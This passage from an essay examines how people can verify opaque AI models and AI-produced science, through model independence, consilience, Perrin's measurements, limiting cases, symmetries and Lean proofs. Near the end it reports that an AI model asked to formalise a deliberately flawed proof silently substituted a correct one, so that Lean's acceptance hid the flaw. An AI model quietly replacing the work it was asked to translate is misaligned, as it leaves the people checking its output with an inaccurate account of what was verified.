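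2. Use different measurement methods. One team might measure strength by pulling samples apart and the other by pressing a hard tip into them. This also brings in some of the strength of an argument from different kinds of evidence.
3. Use different types of model. A neural network and a set of decision trees, for example, are less likely to share a weakness on unfamiliar alloys than two networks with the same architecture.
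4. Avoid a common teacher. Neither team starts from the same pretrained network, trains on the other model's predictions or uses the same simulation to fill gaps in its data.
5. Run a control with no right answer. Each team trains a copy of its model on data in which someone has randomly reassigned the strengths among the alloys, with a separate shuffle for each team. There is then nothing real to learn, so if the copies still agree about new alloys, the agreement comes from the methods.
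6. Measure error correlation on solved cases. An outside laboratory tests alloys that neither team used, and the checkers count how often the two models are wrong together.

The last step matters most, because the others only make shared errors less likely. If two models each get about 10% of 200 solved cases wrong, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about two alloys. If their errors have a correlation of $r = 0.35$, the number would be about eight. With many more models or much rarer errors, the checkers would need more cases.

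Checkers can also use solved cases to estimate the reliability of agreement more directly than with the formula for the effective number. They count how often the models were right when they agreed. In Kohli's experiment, this gave odds of 10 to 1 that a unanimous answer was right, without assuming equal accuracy or equal correlations. But even if the models agreed on 100 solved cases and were right every time, the true error rate for such cases could still be as high as 3%.

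The estimate applies only to alloys like the solved ones. If the models share a weakness on an unfamiliar class of alloys, as the atomic models did on large molecules, a low correlation on familiar alloys will not reveal it. The solved cases should therefore include some of the most unusual alloys the laboratory can make.

Full independence is probably impossible. Both teams choose which quantities to record from the same scientific literature, so both may leave out hydrogen. For large language models, even training on non-overlapping data is hardly practical, because developers want all the text they can get. Making a group of models more independent can also make it less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the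 three leading models from different companies.

### Learning from disagreement

Disagreement between models supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If one model predicts that an alloy will crack under a certain load and another predicts that it won't, at least one of them is wrong, whatever data, methods or teachers they share. When models agree, they may both be wrong because of an error they share.

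Checkers can use disagreement between two models to set a minimum on their error rates before anyone tests an alloy. If the models disagree on 20% of a new set of alloys, their error rates on that set must add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because two models that always agree could both be wrong every time.

People can also use disagreement to decide where to spend their effort. In a simulation with Ding's data, a rule that stopped asking a model once its answers agreed used 60% fewer answers than always asking 50 times, with the same error rate. A laboratory can similarly concentrate on the alloys for which its models' predictions differ, as it would for a crucial experiment.

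The more correlated the models' errors are, the fewer mistakes this method will find. If two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will contradict the first on 70% of the first one's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of $r = 0.35$, that share falls to about 46%. The models would then agree on 73% of all alloys and be wrong about more than a fifth of those. Testing 20 randomly chosen alloys on which the models agree would almost certainly reveal at least one shared mistake.

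## Consilience, or support from different kinds of evidence

Philosophers call it consilience when different kinds of evidence support one theory. For example, a theory built to explain why metal wires harden when they are bent might also correctly predict their electrical resistance without any adjustment. Two alloy models, by contrast, can agree because both learned from the same kind of evidence, such as measurements of strength.

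### Whewell's definition

William Whewell, who coined the term, wrote in *Novum organon renovatum* (1858) that consilience occurs when "an Induction, obtained from one class of facts, coincides with an Induction" from a different class. By an induction he meant a general proposition that connects separate observations through an idea, as Kepler's third law connects the planets' distances and periods.

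Whewell argued in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1847) that people can adjust a false theory until it fits one class of facts, but that it won't then fit a different class by accident. One of his examples is the wavelength of light. Thomas Young calculated it from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly matched his earlier figure from the colours of thin films.

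Covering many subjects is not enough for consilience. A handbook may list the correct hardness and resistance of a thousand alloys, but the hardness figures are no reason to trust the resistance figures. Agreement among twenty networks trained on one set of hardness measurements is not enough either, because all the evidence is of one kind. Many people now use the word for any convergence of evidence, and Fisch shows in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* that later uses differ considerably from Whewell's.

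Whewell knew of no consilient hypothesis that had turned out to be false. But his favourite example, the wave theory of light, at the time described waves in a mechanical ether that filled space. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the wavelength. In that case, consilience was a better guide to the wavelength, which physicists could measure using either class of facts, than to the ether.

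### Thirteen routes to one number

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to settle the question using Avogadro's number, $N$, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen.

One of his methods used microscopic grains suspended in water, which jitter constantly. If molecules striking the grains cause this Brownian motion, the grains should thin out with height as air does. The number $n$ at height $h$ should be

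$$n = n_0\, e^{-N m g h / RT}$$

where $n_0$ is the number at the bottom, $m$ is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. Perrin measured everything except $N$ and solved for it. By October 1908 he had done this with 13,000 grains and got $70.5 \times 10^{22}$, as Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, reports.

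Radium gave another value of $N$. Each gram emits $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ alpha particles a second, and each particle comes from the decay of one atom. The standard amount of radium is 226.5 grams, so it loses about $7.7 \times 10^{12}$ atoms a second. Physicists also knew that a fraction $1.09 \times 10^{-11}$ of radium atoms decays each second. Dividing the number of atoms lost each second by this fraction gives $N = 71 \times 10^{22}$, without any assumptions about grains or water.

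Perrin's *Atoms* (1916) lists thirteen values:

| Phenomenon | Values of $N$, in units of $10^{22}$ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion (height, displacement, rotation, diffusion) | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 |
| Scattered light (cloudy fluids near their critical point, blue sky) | 75, 60 (uncertain) |
| Light from a hot furnace | 64 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity (charge, helium produced, radium lost, energy) | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 |

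If there were no molecules, nothing obvious would make these calculations agree. Suppose that each of five unrelated methods could then give any value from $10^{22}$ to $10^{25}$, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The largest of Perrin's thirteen values is 1.25 times the smallest, and the chance that all five results would fall that close together is about five in a million.

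Coko adds that the researchers could hardly have adjusted their results to match. Perrin felt lucky that others had made most of the measurements at the same time as his, without knowing one another's results. The methods also relied on different auxiliary assumptions, so a mistake about the drag on a grain in water would not affect the radium calculation.

The table makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was. In 1908, measurements of the electron's charge implied values from 43 to 96 in the table's units. That year Victor Henri filmed Brownian motion and found that Einstein's formula for the grains' displacement did not fit. Perrin at first doubted the formula too, but when he tested it with grains whose size he knew accurately, it gave 70.5 again.

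Some errors were probably shared. The modern value is 60.2, and eleven of the thirteen values are above it. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. One possible source is the Brownian measurements, because Perrin used some of the same grains for more than one method. If he underestimated their radius, the values from height and from displacement would both be too high. A shared error of 10% would hardly weaken the case for molecules, but it would mean that the thirteen measurements were not fully independent.

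The method is also less precise than the table suggests. Softbites' *Putting the controversy over atomic-molecular theory to rest* describes a 2006 repeat of the displacement experiment that used three particle sizes and gave values of 82, 64 and 57. These three values are more spread out than Perrin's thirteen.

### What did the agreement prove?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that if molecules did not exist, the agreement would be an astonishing coincidence. John Stuart Mill had already rejected the general form of this argument in the nineteenth century. According to Coko's study of consilience, Mill did not accept that a hypothesis was more likely to be true because it explained different classes of facts.

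van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that the usual story distorts both Perrin's work and its significance. On his view, Perrin gave the theory of molecules an empirical grounding by connecting one of its main quantities to measurements, and did not thereby establish that molecules exist. Robert Hudson doubts that the agreement did much of the work at all. He thinks that Perrin had one very reliable method, the distribution of grains by height, and used it to check the others.

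Coko disagrees with both. He argues that no single method could establish both its value of $N$ and what it assumed, such as the assumption that the usual law of drag holds for grains so small. When methods with different assumptions gave the same number, their agreement supported the number and the assumptions together. This partly answers Duhem, because anyone who blamed the auxiliary assumptions would have to find a separate mistake in each method and explain why the mistakes all led to nearly the same value.

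Others question how much Perrin's own experiments established. Smith and Seth (2020), in *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory*, ask what his results would show without the assumption that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule of the liquid around it. Miyake and Smith (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, argue that philosophers should look instead at the period after the late 1920s, when stable measurements of molecular quantities first became possible.

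Part of Perrin's result does not depend on how this dispute ends. He pointed out that the thirteen equations all contain $N$, so eliminating it leaves twelve equations with only observable quantities. One of them uses the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace to predict how fast grains diffuse in water. People can test that relation whether or not they believe in molecules, and if it holds, furnaces and grains have something in common that needs explaining. Perrin added that nobody would have found such relations without the idea of molecules.

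### When the parts of a theory are unconnected

Whewell compared a false theory to a machine whose badly fitting parts stay together only while its builder presses on them. In the particle theory of light, for example, each new phenomenon required a new supposition, until the particles had sides and periodic "fits". He could see these additions because people had written them down. A network that predicts both the hardness and the resistance of wires may also consist of unconnected parts, but its users can't see those parts.

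Marc Lange calls such a theory an arbitrary conjunction, in which learning that one claim is true gives no reason to believe another. Suppose the network's hardness part and its resistance part each have a 20% chance of being right, independently of each other. The chance that both are right is 4%. If tests then establish the hardness part beyond doubt, the chance that both are right rises to 20%. The chance that the resistance part is right is still 20%, so the tests haven't supported that part, even though the rise looks like strong support for the whole model.

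The philosopher Malcolm Forster looked for the sign of a real connection in independent measurements of one quantity. According to Newton, the strength of the Earth's gravity depends on its mass $M$ multiplied by a constant $G$. Falling objects accelerate at $g$ = 9.81 metres per second squared at a distance $R_E$ from the Earth's centre, so

$$GM = g R_E^2 \approx 3.98 \times 10^{14}$$

in metric units. The Moon's distance $r$ and orbital period $P$ give

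$$GM = \frac{4\pi^2 r^3}{P^2} \approx 4.02 \times 10^{14}$$

A theory with one constant for falling objects and another for the Moon would fit each set of data as well as Newton's does. The evidence for Newton's theory is that the two constants are nearly equal. This comparison also depends on auxiliary assumptions. Whewell relates that Newton's first calculation had the Moon falling 13 feet in the time it should have fallen 16, and that Newton put the idea aside. The usual explanation is that Newton had the wrong size for the Earth.

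To make Forster's comparison, people have to know which quantity to calculate from each set of data. Nobody can read off one value of $GM$ from an opaque network's predictions about falling objects and another from its predictions about the Moon.

Wayne Myrvold's account needs only the probabilities that a theory gives to observations. For him, a theory $T$ unifies two bodies of facts, $A$ and $B$, if it makes one informative about the other. He measures this by

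$$U = \log_2 \frac{P(B \mid A, T)}{P(B \mid T)} - \log_2 \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

The first term is how much information $A$ gives about $B$ to someone who accepts the theory. The second subtracts the information $A$ would give them about $B$ without the theory.

Suppose half the wires in a batch have many dislocations, the line defects that make metal harder to bend, and nobody knows which half. A unified theory implies that wires with many dislocations are both hard and highly resistive, and that the others are neither. A patchwork theory gives each wire a 50% chance of being hard and, separately, a 50% chance of being highly resistive. The two theories predict hardness alone equally well, and resistance alone equally well. But if each of ten wires turns out to be either both hard and highly resistive or neither, each one doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the unified theory,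 which counts as one bit in Myrvold's measure. The ratio for all ten wires is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

By this standard, the makers of the patchwork could turn it into a unified theory by adding a rule that hard wires have high resistance, even if they had no idea why. Myrvold later argued that only this kind of unification adds to a theory's support, and that explaining facts by a common origin adds nothing by itself. This view suits opaque models, because testers can measure whether one fact helps to predict another but can't see whether the model contains a common cause. However, a network that receives a wire's full history may predict its hardness and resistance so precisely that measuring one doesn't help to predict the other. To use Myrvold's idea, testers have to withhold some of the history and see whether a hardness reading improves the network's prediction of resistance.

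### Training on one field and testing on another

Checkers can look for a connection by training a network on one field only. Suppose they train it on the hardness of thousands of wires and no measurements of resistance. It then has no output for resistance, so they give it 20 wires of known resistance to learn from and test it on 200 others. The result means little without controls, as these invented figures illustrate:

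| What the network learned first | Average error in resistance |
|---|---|
| The real hardness of each wire | 4% |
| Nothing | 10% |
| Hardness values shuffled among the wires | 9% |

The second network learned about resistance from the 20 wires alone, so the first network gained 6 percentage points from its earlier training. The third network had the same inputs and amount of practice as the first, but it learned hardness values that had nothing to do with the wires. It gained only one point, so most of the first network's benefit came from real facts about hardness. If the third network had reached 5%, the benefit would have come mainly from practice with descriptions of wires.

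Another control is a network trained on the resistance of thousands of wires but not on their hardness. If its error is 3%, and a network trained on both properties together also reaches 3%, that result is no evidence of a connection between them, because resistance data alone are enough for that accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network in a similar way, with orbits as the first field and forces as the second. Liu and colleagues' objection about the encoding shows that transfer may fail because of how the network received its data. It may also fail because the second field depends on something the first does not reveal.

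A successful transfer shows that the two fields share something, but not what it is. The network may have learned how much each wire had been bent, which affects both hardness and resistance, without learning anything about dislocations. Similarly, random sets of genes predicted cancer outcomes because so many genes vary with cell division. A laboratory could separate the two explanations by gently heating some bent wires, which removes dislocations without changing how much the wires had been bent. Resistance should then fall along with hardness, and a network that had learned only the amount of bending would not predict either change.

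### Altering a shared quantity

A second kind of test uses one field to set the value of a quantity, then changes that value and checks whether predictions in another field still hold. Perrin's readers could do this on paper by taking $N$ from the grains, doubling it, and seeing whether the predicted light from a furnace was still right. Developers have to prepare a network for this test. They can design its first part so that everything it learns about a wire from the hardness data passes through a single number, $s$. They then freeze that part and train a second part to predict resistance from $s$.

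If testers now give each wire another wire's $s$ and the resistance predictions become much less accurate, the second part was using $s$, but possibly only as a label to look up wires it had already been given. To check for this, the testers should use new wires and change $s$ by small amounts. In many metals, dislocations add strength in proportion to the square root of their density, and add resistance in proportion to the density itself. If $s$ stands for that density, a change that raises the predicted added strength by 20% should raise the predicted added resistance by 44%, because $1.2^2 = 1.44$. There would be no reason to expect this relationship if $s$ were only a label.

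Predictions may also collapse because almost any change to a network's internal numbers damages it. As a control, the testers can change a different internal number by a similar amount. They can also check whether predictions of properties unrelated to dislocations, such as the wire's density, stay the same.

Nobody has to follow the model's workings to do this test, though it isn't strictly an outside check because it interferes with them. It works less well on a network whose developers didn't plan for it, because the network may hold several copies of the same information. Changing one copy may then have no effect, even if hardness and resistance depend on the same quantity. Finding similar internal representations can't replace the test, since a network can represent two fields in similar ways without using one to predict the other.

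Neither test is conclusive, but both can change how much success in one field should count in another. Suppose a network has succeeded on hardness, and there is a 50% chance that it is unified. Its resistance predictions have an 80% chance of being right if it is unified and a 20% chance if it is a patchwork, which makes 50% overall. If a unified network passes the transfer test 80% of the time and a patchwork passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the network is unified to 80%, and the chance that its resistance predictions are right to 68%. The laboratory would still have to measure resistance.

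### Two models with identical outputs

Two frozen models could give exactly the same answers about every possible wire. One, the unified model, calculates the density of dislocations and derives both hardness and resistance from it. The other, the patchwork, contains two enormous tables, one for each property.

No experiment on wires can distinguish the models, because their predictions never differ. Giving them a hardness reading and asking for resistance doesn't help either if they also give the same answers there. The tables would take up more space than a formula, but a trained network usually has far more adjustable numbers than it needs, so its size is only a weak clue to how simple its method is.

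Changing the models' internal numbers could distinguish the unified model from the patchwork. Raising the density in the unified model changes its predictions of both hardness and resistance, whereas changing the hardness table in the patchwork affects only hardness. Further training might also distinguish them. Suppose developers train both models on new hardness measurements for a type of alloy whose hardness the models had predicted wrongly. The unified model may correct its estimate of the density and so change its resistance predictions too, while the patchwork corrects only its hardness table. The two models would then predict different resistances, and a laboratory could measure the resistance to see which was right. But this depends on how the developers retrain the models. If they adjust only the last step of the unified model, which converts density into hardness, its resistance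 predictions will stay the same, as the patchwork's do.

The training history would also help. If the developers of the unified model had fixed its method before anyone measured resistance, and its resistance predictions then came true, they would have the success without adjustment that Whewell wanted. The developers of the patchwork could have filled in the resistance table only by copying resistance data or by guessing.

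Someone who knew that the two models had identical outputs would still have to trust their resistance predictions equally, because any evidence for the unified model's predictions is also evidence for the patchwork's. Users of a single opaque network don't know whether any unified theory would give the same answers, so they can't use evidence for such a theory to support the network's answers.

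## Consistency with established results and formal proof

To test a network's predictions about the resistance of wires, a laboratory has to measure new wires. Checkers can also compare a theory with what scientists already know, which usually costs much less. Scientists use the word "consistency" for four different demands, and people can test three of them by querying a theory they can't read:

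| Demand | Can people test it by querying the theory? | What reading the theory would add |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with accepted data | Yes | Which data its makers fitted |
| It reproduces older theories in limiting cases | Yes, for the cases they try | Proof for the whole range |
| It respects conservation laws and symmetries | Yes, for the cases they try | Whether its makers built them in |
| It follows from accepted axioms | No, they need an explicit statement | The derivation itself |

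### Accepted data and copied errors

Checkers can use the alloy model to predict the strength of every alloy in a handbook and compare the predictions with the listed values. Large disagreements count against the model, unless the handbook is wrong. Agreement is weak evidence for the model if the handbook was in its training data, and a language model trained on the scientific literature may match that literature just by reproducing it.

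Errors in the handbook can reveal copying. Suppose unpublished measurements show that 20 of the handbook's 1,000 strengths are wrong. A model that has learned how strength depends on composition should usually come closer to the new values, while a model that memorised the handbook will repeat the old ones. If it repeats 18 of the 20 errors, its agreement with the other 980 entries is evidence of little besides memorisation. This test is unnecessary for a formula with three constants, which cannot store a thousand strengths.

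### Kinetic energy at low speed

For relativity, low speed is a limiting case, where Newton's well-tested results should reappear. In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$. In relativity, it has

$$K = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a mass of one kilogram, the two formulas give:

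| Speed | Newtonian energy (joules) | Relativistic energy (joules) | Relativistic excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | $4.4938 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.4941 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.0075% |
| 10% of light speed | $4.494 \times 10^{14}$ | $4.528 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.76% |
| 50% of light speed | $1.123 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.390 \times 10^{16}$ | 24% |

Someone who can read the relativistic formula for kinetic energy can expand it as $\frac{1}{2}mv^2\left(1 + \frac{3}{4}\frac{v^2}{c^2} + \dots\right)$ and see that the correction to the Newtonian value vanishes at low speed. If a network predicted these energies, its users could query it at lower and lower speeds and check that the fractional correction shrinks about a hundredfold each time the speed falls tenfold. This is a stricter test than rough agreement at one speed. But if the network's predictions are accurate only to 0.1%, its users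 can't detect the correction at 1% of light speed, where it is about 0.0075%.

False theories can pass this test too. The invented kinetic energy formula $\frac{1}{2}mv^2(1 + v^2/c^2)$ also reduces to Newton's at low speed, and at half the speed of light it is still within about 1% of the relativistic value. At 90% of light speed, it gives little more than half the correct energy. A failure is therefore usually more informative than a pass. If 99% of right theories and 60% of wrong ones reproduce Newton's results, a pass multiplies the odds that a theory is right by only 1.65, while a failure multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 40.

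A pass is stronger evidence if the developers withheld the limiting case from training. They could train the network only on particles faster than 30% of light speed, then test it on slow ones. Giving Newton's values for the slow particles would be a novel prediction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network could still be accurate for fast particles. With a language model, checkers should ask for numbers calculated from the new theory. If they only ask whether the theory agrees with Newton at low speed, the model may repeat what textbooks say about relativity.

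### Symmetries and conservation laws

A theory has a symmetry if some change to its inputs leaves its predictions the same or changes them in a matching way. The alloy model should predict the same strength whichever order the elements are listed in, whether 70% iron and 30% nickel or 30% nickel and 70% iron. A program can quickly try all 120 orders of five elements. If testers rotate a simulated solar system by 90 degrees, an orbit model's predicted positions should also rotate by 90 degrees.

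Checking predictions against conservation laws takes a little more work, because testers have to calculate the conserved quantity, such as a planet's energy, from the positions and speeds that a network predicts. If the network predicts that the planet will return to the same distance from its star moving 1% faster, the planet's kinetic energy will have risen by about 2% with nothing to supply the increase. Testers can check this without knowing how the network works, as long as they know the formula for energy.

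Developers can also build a conservation law into a network. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn a single function $H$ of positions $q$ and momenta $p$. The predicted motion then follows from

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

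These equations keep $H$ constant whatever function the network learns. People can therefore know from the design alone that the network conserves something, even if they can't follow its calculations. But $H$ may differ from the true energy, and a network of this design would predict that a pendulum with friction swings forever.

If a network's design guarantees that it obeys a conservation law, passing a test of that law is no evidence for the network, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Evidence has to come from predictions that the design doesn't determine. Another common method only penalises a network during training when it breaks a physical law. Cornelio and colleagues point out that such penalties can't guarantee that the finished network obeys the law, so the test is still worth running.

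### Deriving a formula from axioms

Querying can't show that a theory follows from accepted axioms, because a derivation needs a statement to derive. If there is an explicit formula, however, a program can do the reading. AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues described in 2023, was an early system of this type. It takes measurements, a set of axioms, and limits on how complicated the formula may be, and works in three steps:

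1. A search program finds formulas that roughly fit the data.
2. A theorem prover tests whether each formula follows from the axioms. If it doesn't, the system estimates how far the formula's predictions are from those of a formula that does.
3. The system ranks the candidates by their error on the data and their distance from the axioms.

Kepler's third law shows why the second step helps. With distances $D$ measured in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods $P$ in years, the law is $P = D^{1.5}$. If the measurements have errors of 3%, data on the six planets Kepler knew can't rule out $P = D^{1.51}$, which gives a period only 2.3% different even for Saturn, the farthest of the six. Only the first formula follows from Newton's laws.

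AI-Hilbert, a later system, uses the axioms while it searches, and returns a certificate that people can check. For a circular orbit around a star of mass $M$, two axioms are enough. Gravity keeps the planet on its circle, so $GM - \omega^2D^3 = 0$, where $\omega$ is its angular speed. It completes a circle in one period, so $\omega P - 2\pi = 0$. A certificate for Kepler's law would be

$$GMP^2 - 4\pi^2D^3 = P^2(GM - \omega^2D^3) + D^3(\omega P + 2\pi)(\omega P - 2\pi)$$

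Each term on the right has a factor that the axioms set to zero, so the left side is also zero, which is Kepler's law. Anyone can confirm the certificate by multiplying out the brackets, without knowing how the program found it. AI-Hilbert handles only polynomials and, in some cases, ratios of polynomials.

Both systems need axioms that people have agreed on and written down. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that this limits them to particular problems in the physical sciences. Biologists rarely have such axioms, and even physicists have no single set, because quantum mechanics and general relativity are not consistent with each other. These systems also cannot derive a trained network. Researchers could first look for a formula that matches the network's outputs, as in the orbit study, but a derivation of that formula might not hold for the network.

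### A formula for gluons

A recent formula from particle physics passed a limiting-case test and several symmetry tests, and is also supported by a derivation. Gluons carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability that gluons scatter in a given way from a quantity called an amplitude, and the calculation grows very rapidly with the number of gluons, $n$. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion.

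Physicists often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found an exception. The usual argument depends on a mathematical choice that is impossible when the gluons' momenta partly line up in a certain way. This doesn't happen in ordinary spacetime, but it does in a mathematical space with two dimensions of time and two of space.

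Guevara and colleagues give amplitudes for up to six gluons, where the general expression already has 32 terms. When one minus gluon decays into plus gluons, the expressions reduce to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

$$A_{1\cdots n} = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \left(s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

Each $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the momenta of the gluons in its subscript, so the amplitude is always 1, 0 or −1.

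A pattern that holds for three, four, five and six gluons may fail for seven. Joining two, three, four or five points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 regions, but six points give at most 31. An internal OpenAI model therefore had to prove the gluon formula for every number of gluons $n$. The researchers checked the solution by hand using the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

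The limiting case is Weinberg's soft theorem, which concerns a gluon whose energy approaches zero. If that is the last gluon, the amplitude should become the amplitude for the others, multiplied by $\frac{1}{2}(s_{n-1,n} + s_{n,1})$. For four gluons, conservation of momentum turns the formula into

$$A_{1234} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{12} + s_{23}) \times \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{34} + s_{41})$$

The first factor is the amplitude for three gluons, and the second is the one the theorem requires. The formula also satisfies several identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. Guevara and colleagues remark that none of these properties is obvious from the formula, so even people who could read it had to check them by calculation.

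If the derivation is right, the formula must satisfy the soft theorem and the identities, so those checks are mainly useful for catching mistakes in the derivation. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, but this matters little because the proof is short enough for other physicists to check. No experiment can test the formula directly, because its special conditions don't exist in ordinary spacetime. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

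### When the established result is wrong

A checker who insisted on consistency with established results would have rejected the gluon formula, because it gives amplitudes of 1 and −1 where many physicists expected zero. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected to such demands in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that if two theories fit the existing data equally well but contradict each other elsewhere, requiring new theories to agree with accepted ones favours the older theory only because it came first.

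Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. According to Newton, gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth's centre, so a stone dropped from 100 metres accelerates about 0.003% faster at the bottom than at the top. Nobody in Newton's time could have measured the difference, but requiring strict consistency with Galileo's law would have ruled out Newton's theory.

Feyerabend added that scientists may need a rival theory to recognise evidence against the accepted one. Strict nineteenth-century thermodynamics implied that water at an even temperature can't keep pushing a grain about. Brownian motion contradicts this, but physicists needed the theory of molecules to understand why, and that theory was inconsistent with strict thermodynamics.

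Defenders of consistency can reply that a new theory needs to recover only the old theory's tested successes, to within the accuracy of the tests. Newton's theory meets this weaker demand, because its results differ from Galileo's by less than he could have detected. So does the theory of molecules, since the fluctuations that move a microscopic grain are far too small to affect a steam engine. The gluon formula still gives zero amplitude for ordinary arrangements of momenta, where the usual argument is sound.

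The weak force, which causes some radioactive decays, is a harder test for both sides. Until 1956 most physicists assumed that the laws of nature were the same for left and right. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang then pointed out that there was good evidence for this symmetry in other forces but none for the weak force. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues lined up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei and found that more electrons came out in one direction along the spin axis than in the other. If a machine had proposed an asymmetric theory in 1955, strict consistency would have ruled it out, but the weaker demand would have allowed it because nobody had tested the symmetry in the weak force.

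A year later the weaker demand would have failed as well. In 1957 two pairs of physicists, George Sudarshan with Robert Marshak and Richard Feynman with Murray Gell-Mann, proposed a theory of the weak force that contradicted several published experiments, including one on the decay of helium-6. They suggested that the experiments were wrong, and new measurements supported the theory. A theory that recovered every supposed success would therefore have been wrong.

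These physicists trusted their theory partly because they could read it and see that it described all weak decays in the same simple way. People who use a theory they can't read have only its record to go on. Suppose they estimate from that record that the odds are 20 to 1 that the theory is right, and that 5% of accepted measurements are wrong. If a wrong theory would contradict a given measurement half the time, one conflict lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and four independent conflicts lower them to 1 to 500. Checkers who see one conflict should therefore have someone repeat the measurement before they discard the theory. After four, they would need a strong reason to keep it, and they are unlikely to find one in a theory that nobody can read.

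### What Lean checks

A program can check a mathematical proof in full because the proof doesn't depend on measurements and mathematicians largely agree on their axioms. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. It rejects an invalid step whether a person or a machine wrote it. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so checkers also confirm that the proof has no such gaps and no extra axioms. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the stated premises, even if no one understands why.

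The formal statement may still not mean what its authors intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0, because Lean's functions must return some value for every input. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something different in an unusual case. Its conditions may also contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof that every alloy with grains both narrower than 10 nanometres and wider than 20 is infinitely strong, because no such alloy exists.

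People have to read the statement and the definitions behind it but not the proof, which is a much smaller job. Mint reports that the physicists who accepted OpenAI's result about Yang–Mills theory compared the formal version with the problem it was supposed to solve. The code ran to about a million lines.

Sometimes a proof also depends on something outside the published code. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published five days later, the proof relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. The newspaper said that no outsider had reported checking the statement of the Riemann proof either, but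 the Lean and Mathlib communities had already certified that statement.

Lean also can't check whether premises fit the world. It could verify that a lone planet obeying Newton's laws moves in a fixed ellipse, but Mercury's actual orbit shifts. A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speed would show that they describe fluids imperfectly, since real fluids can't move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules.

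### The paper and the code for Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) makes a narrower claim than Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Two of the official problem's four versions, C and D, can be settled by showing that the fluid's motion breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI claims to have proved both. Its agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

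Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code OpenAI published with its written paper doesn't verify that paper. An AI system's translation of a written proof into Lean usually counts as successful if Lean accepts the result, so the system can repair or replace the original argument while translating it.

They tried this with a deliberately bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong, since at $x = 0$ it gives −1 instead of 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, but the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

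Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, but the closest result in the code needs $m+5$. The code also proves a different bound on an effect of pressure, using a different method. They accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong.

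The mismatch between the paper and the code hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because a program may not have checked the version they read. They should rely on the statement in the code. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

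Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no method can guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text, because resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a single paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves and found it delicate and slow.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

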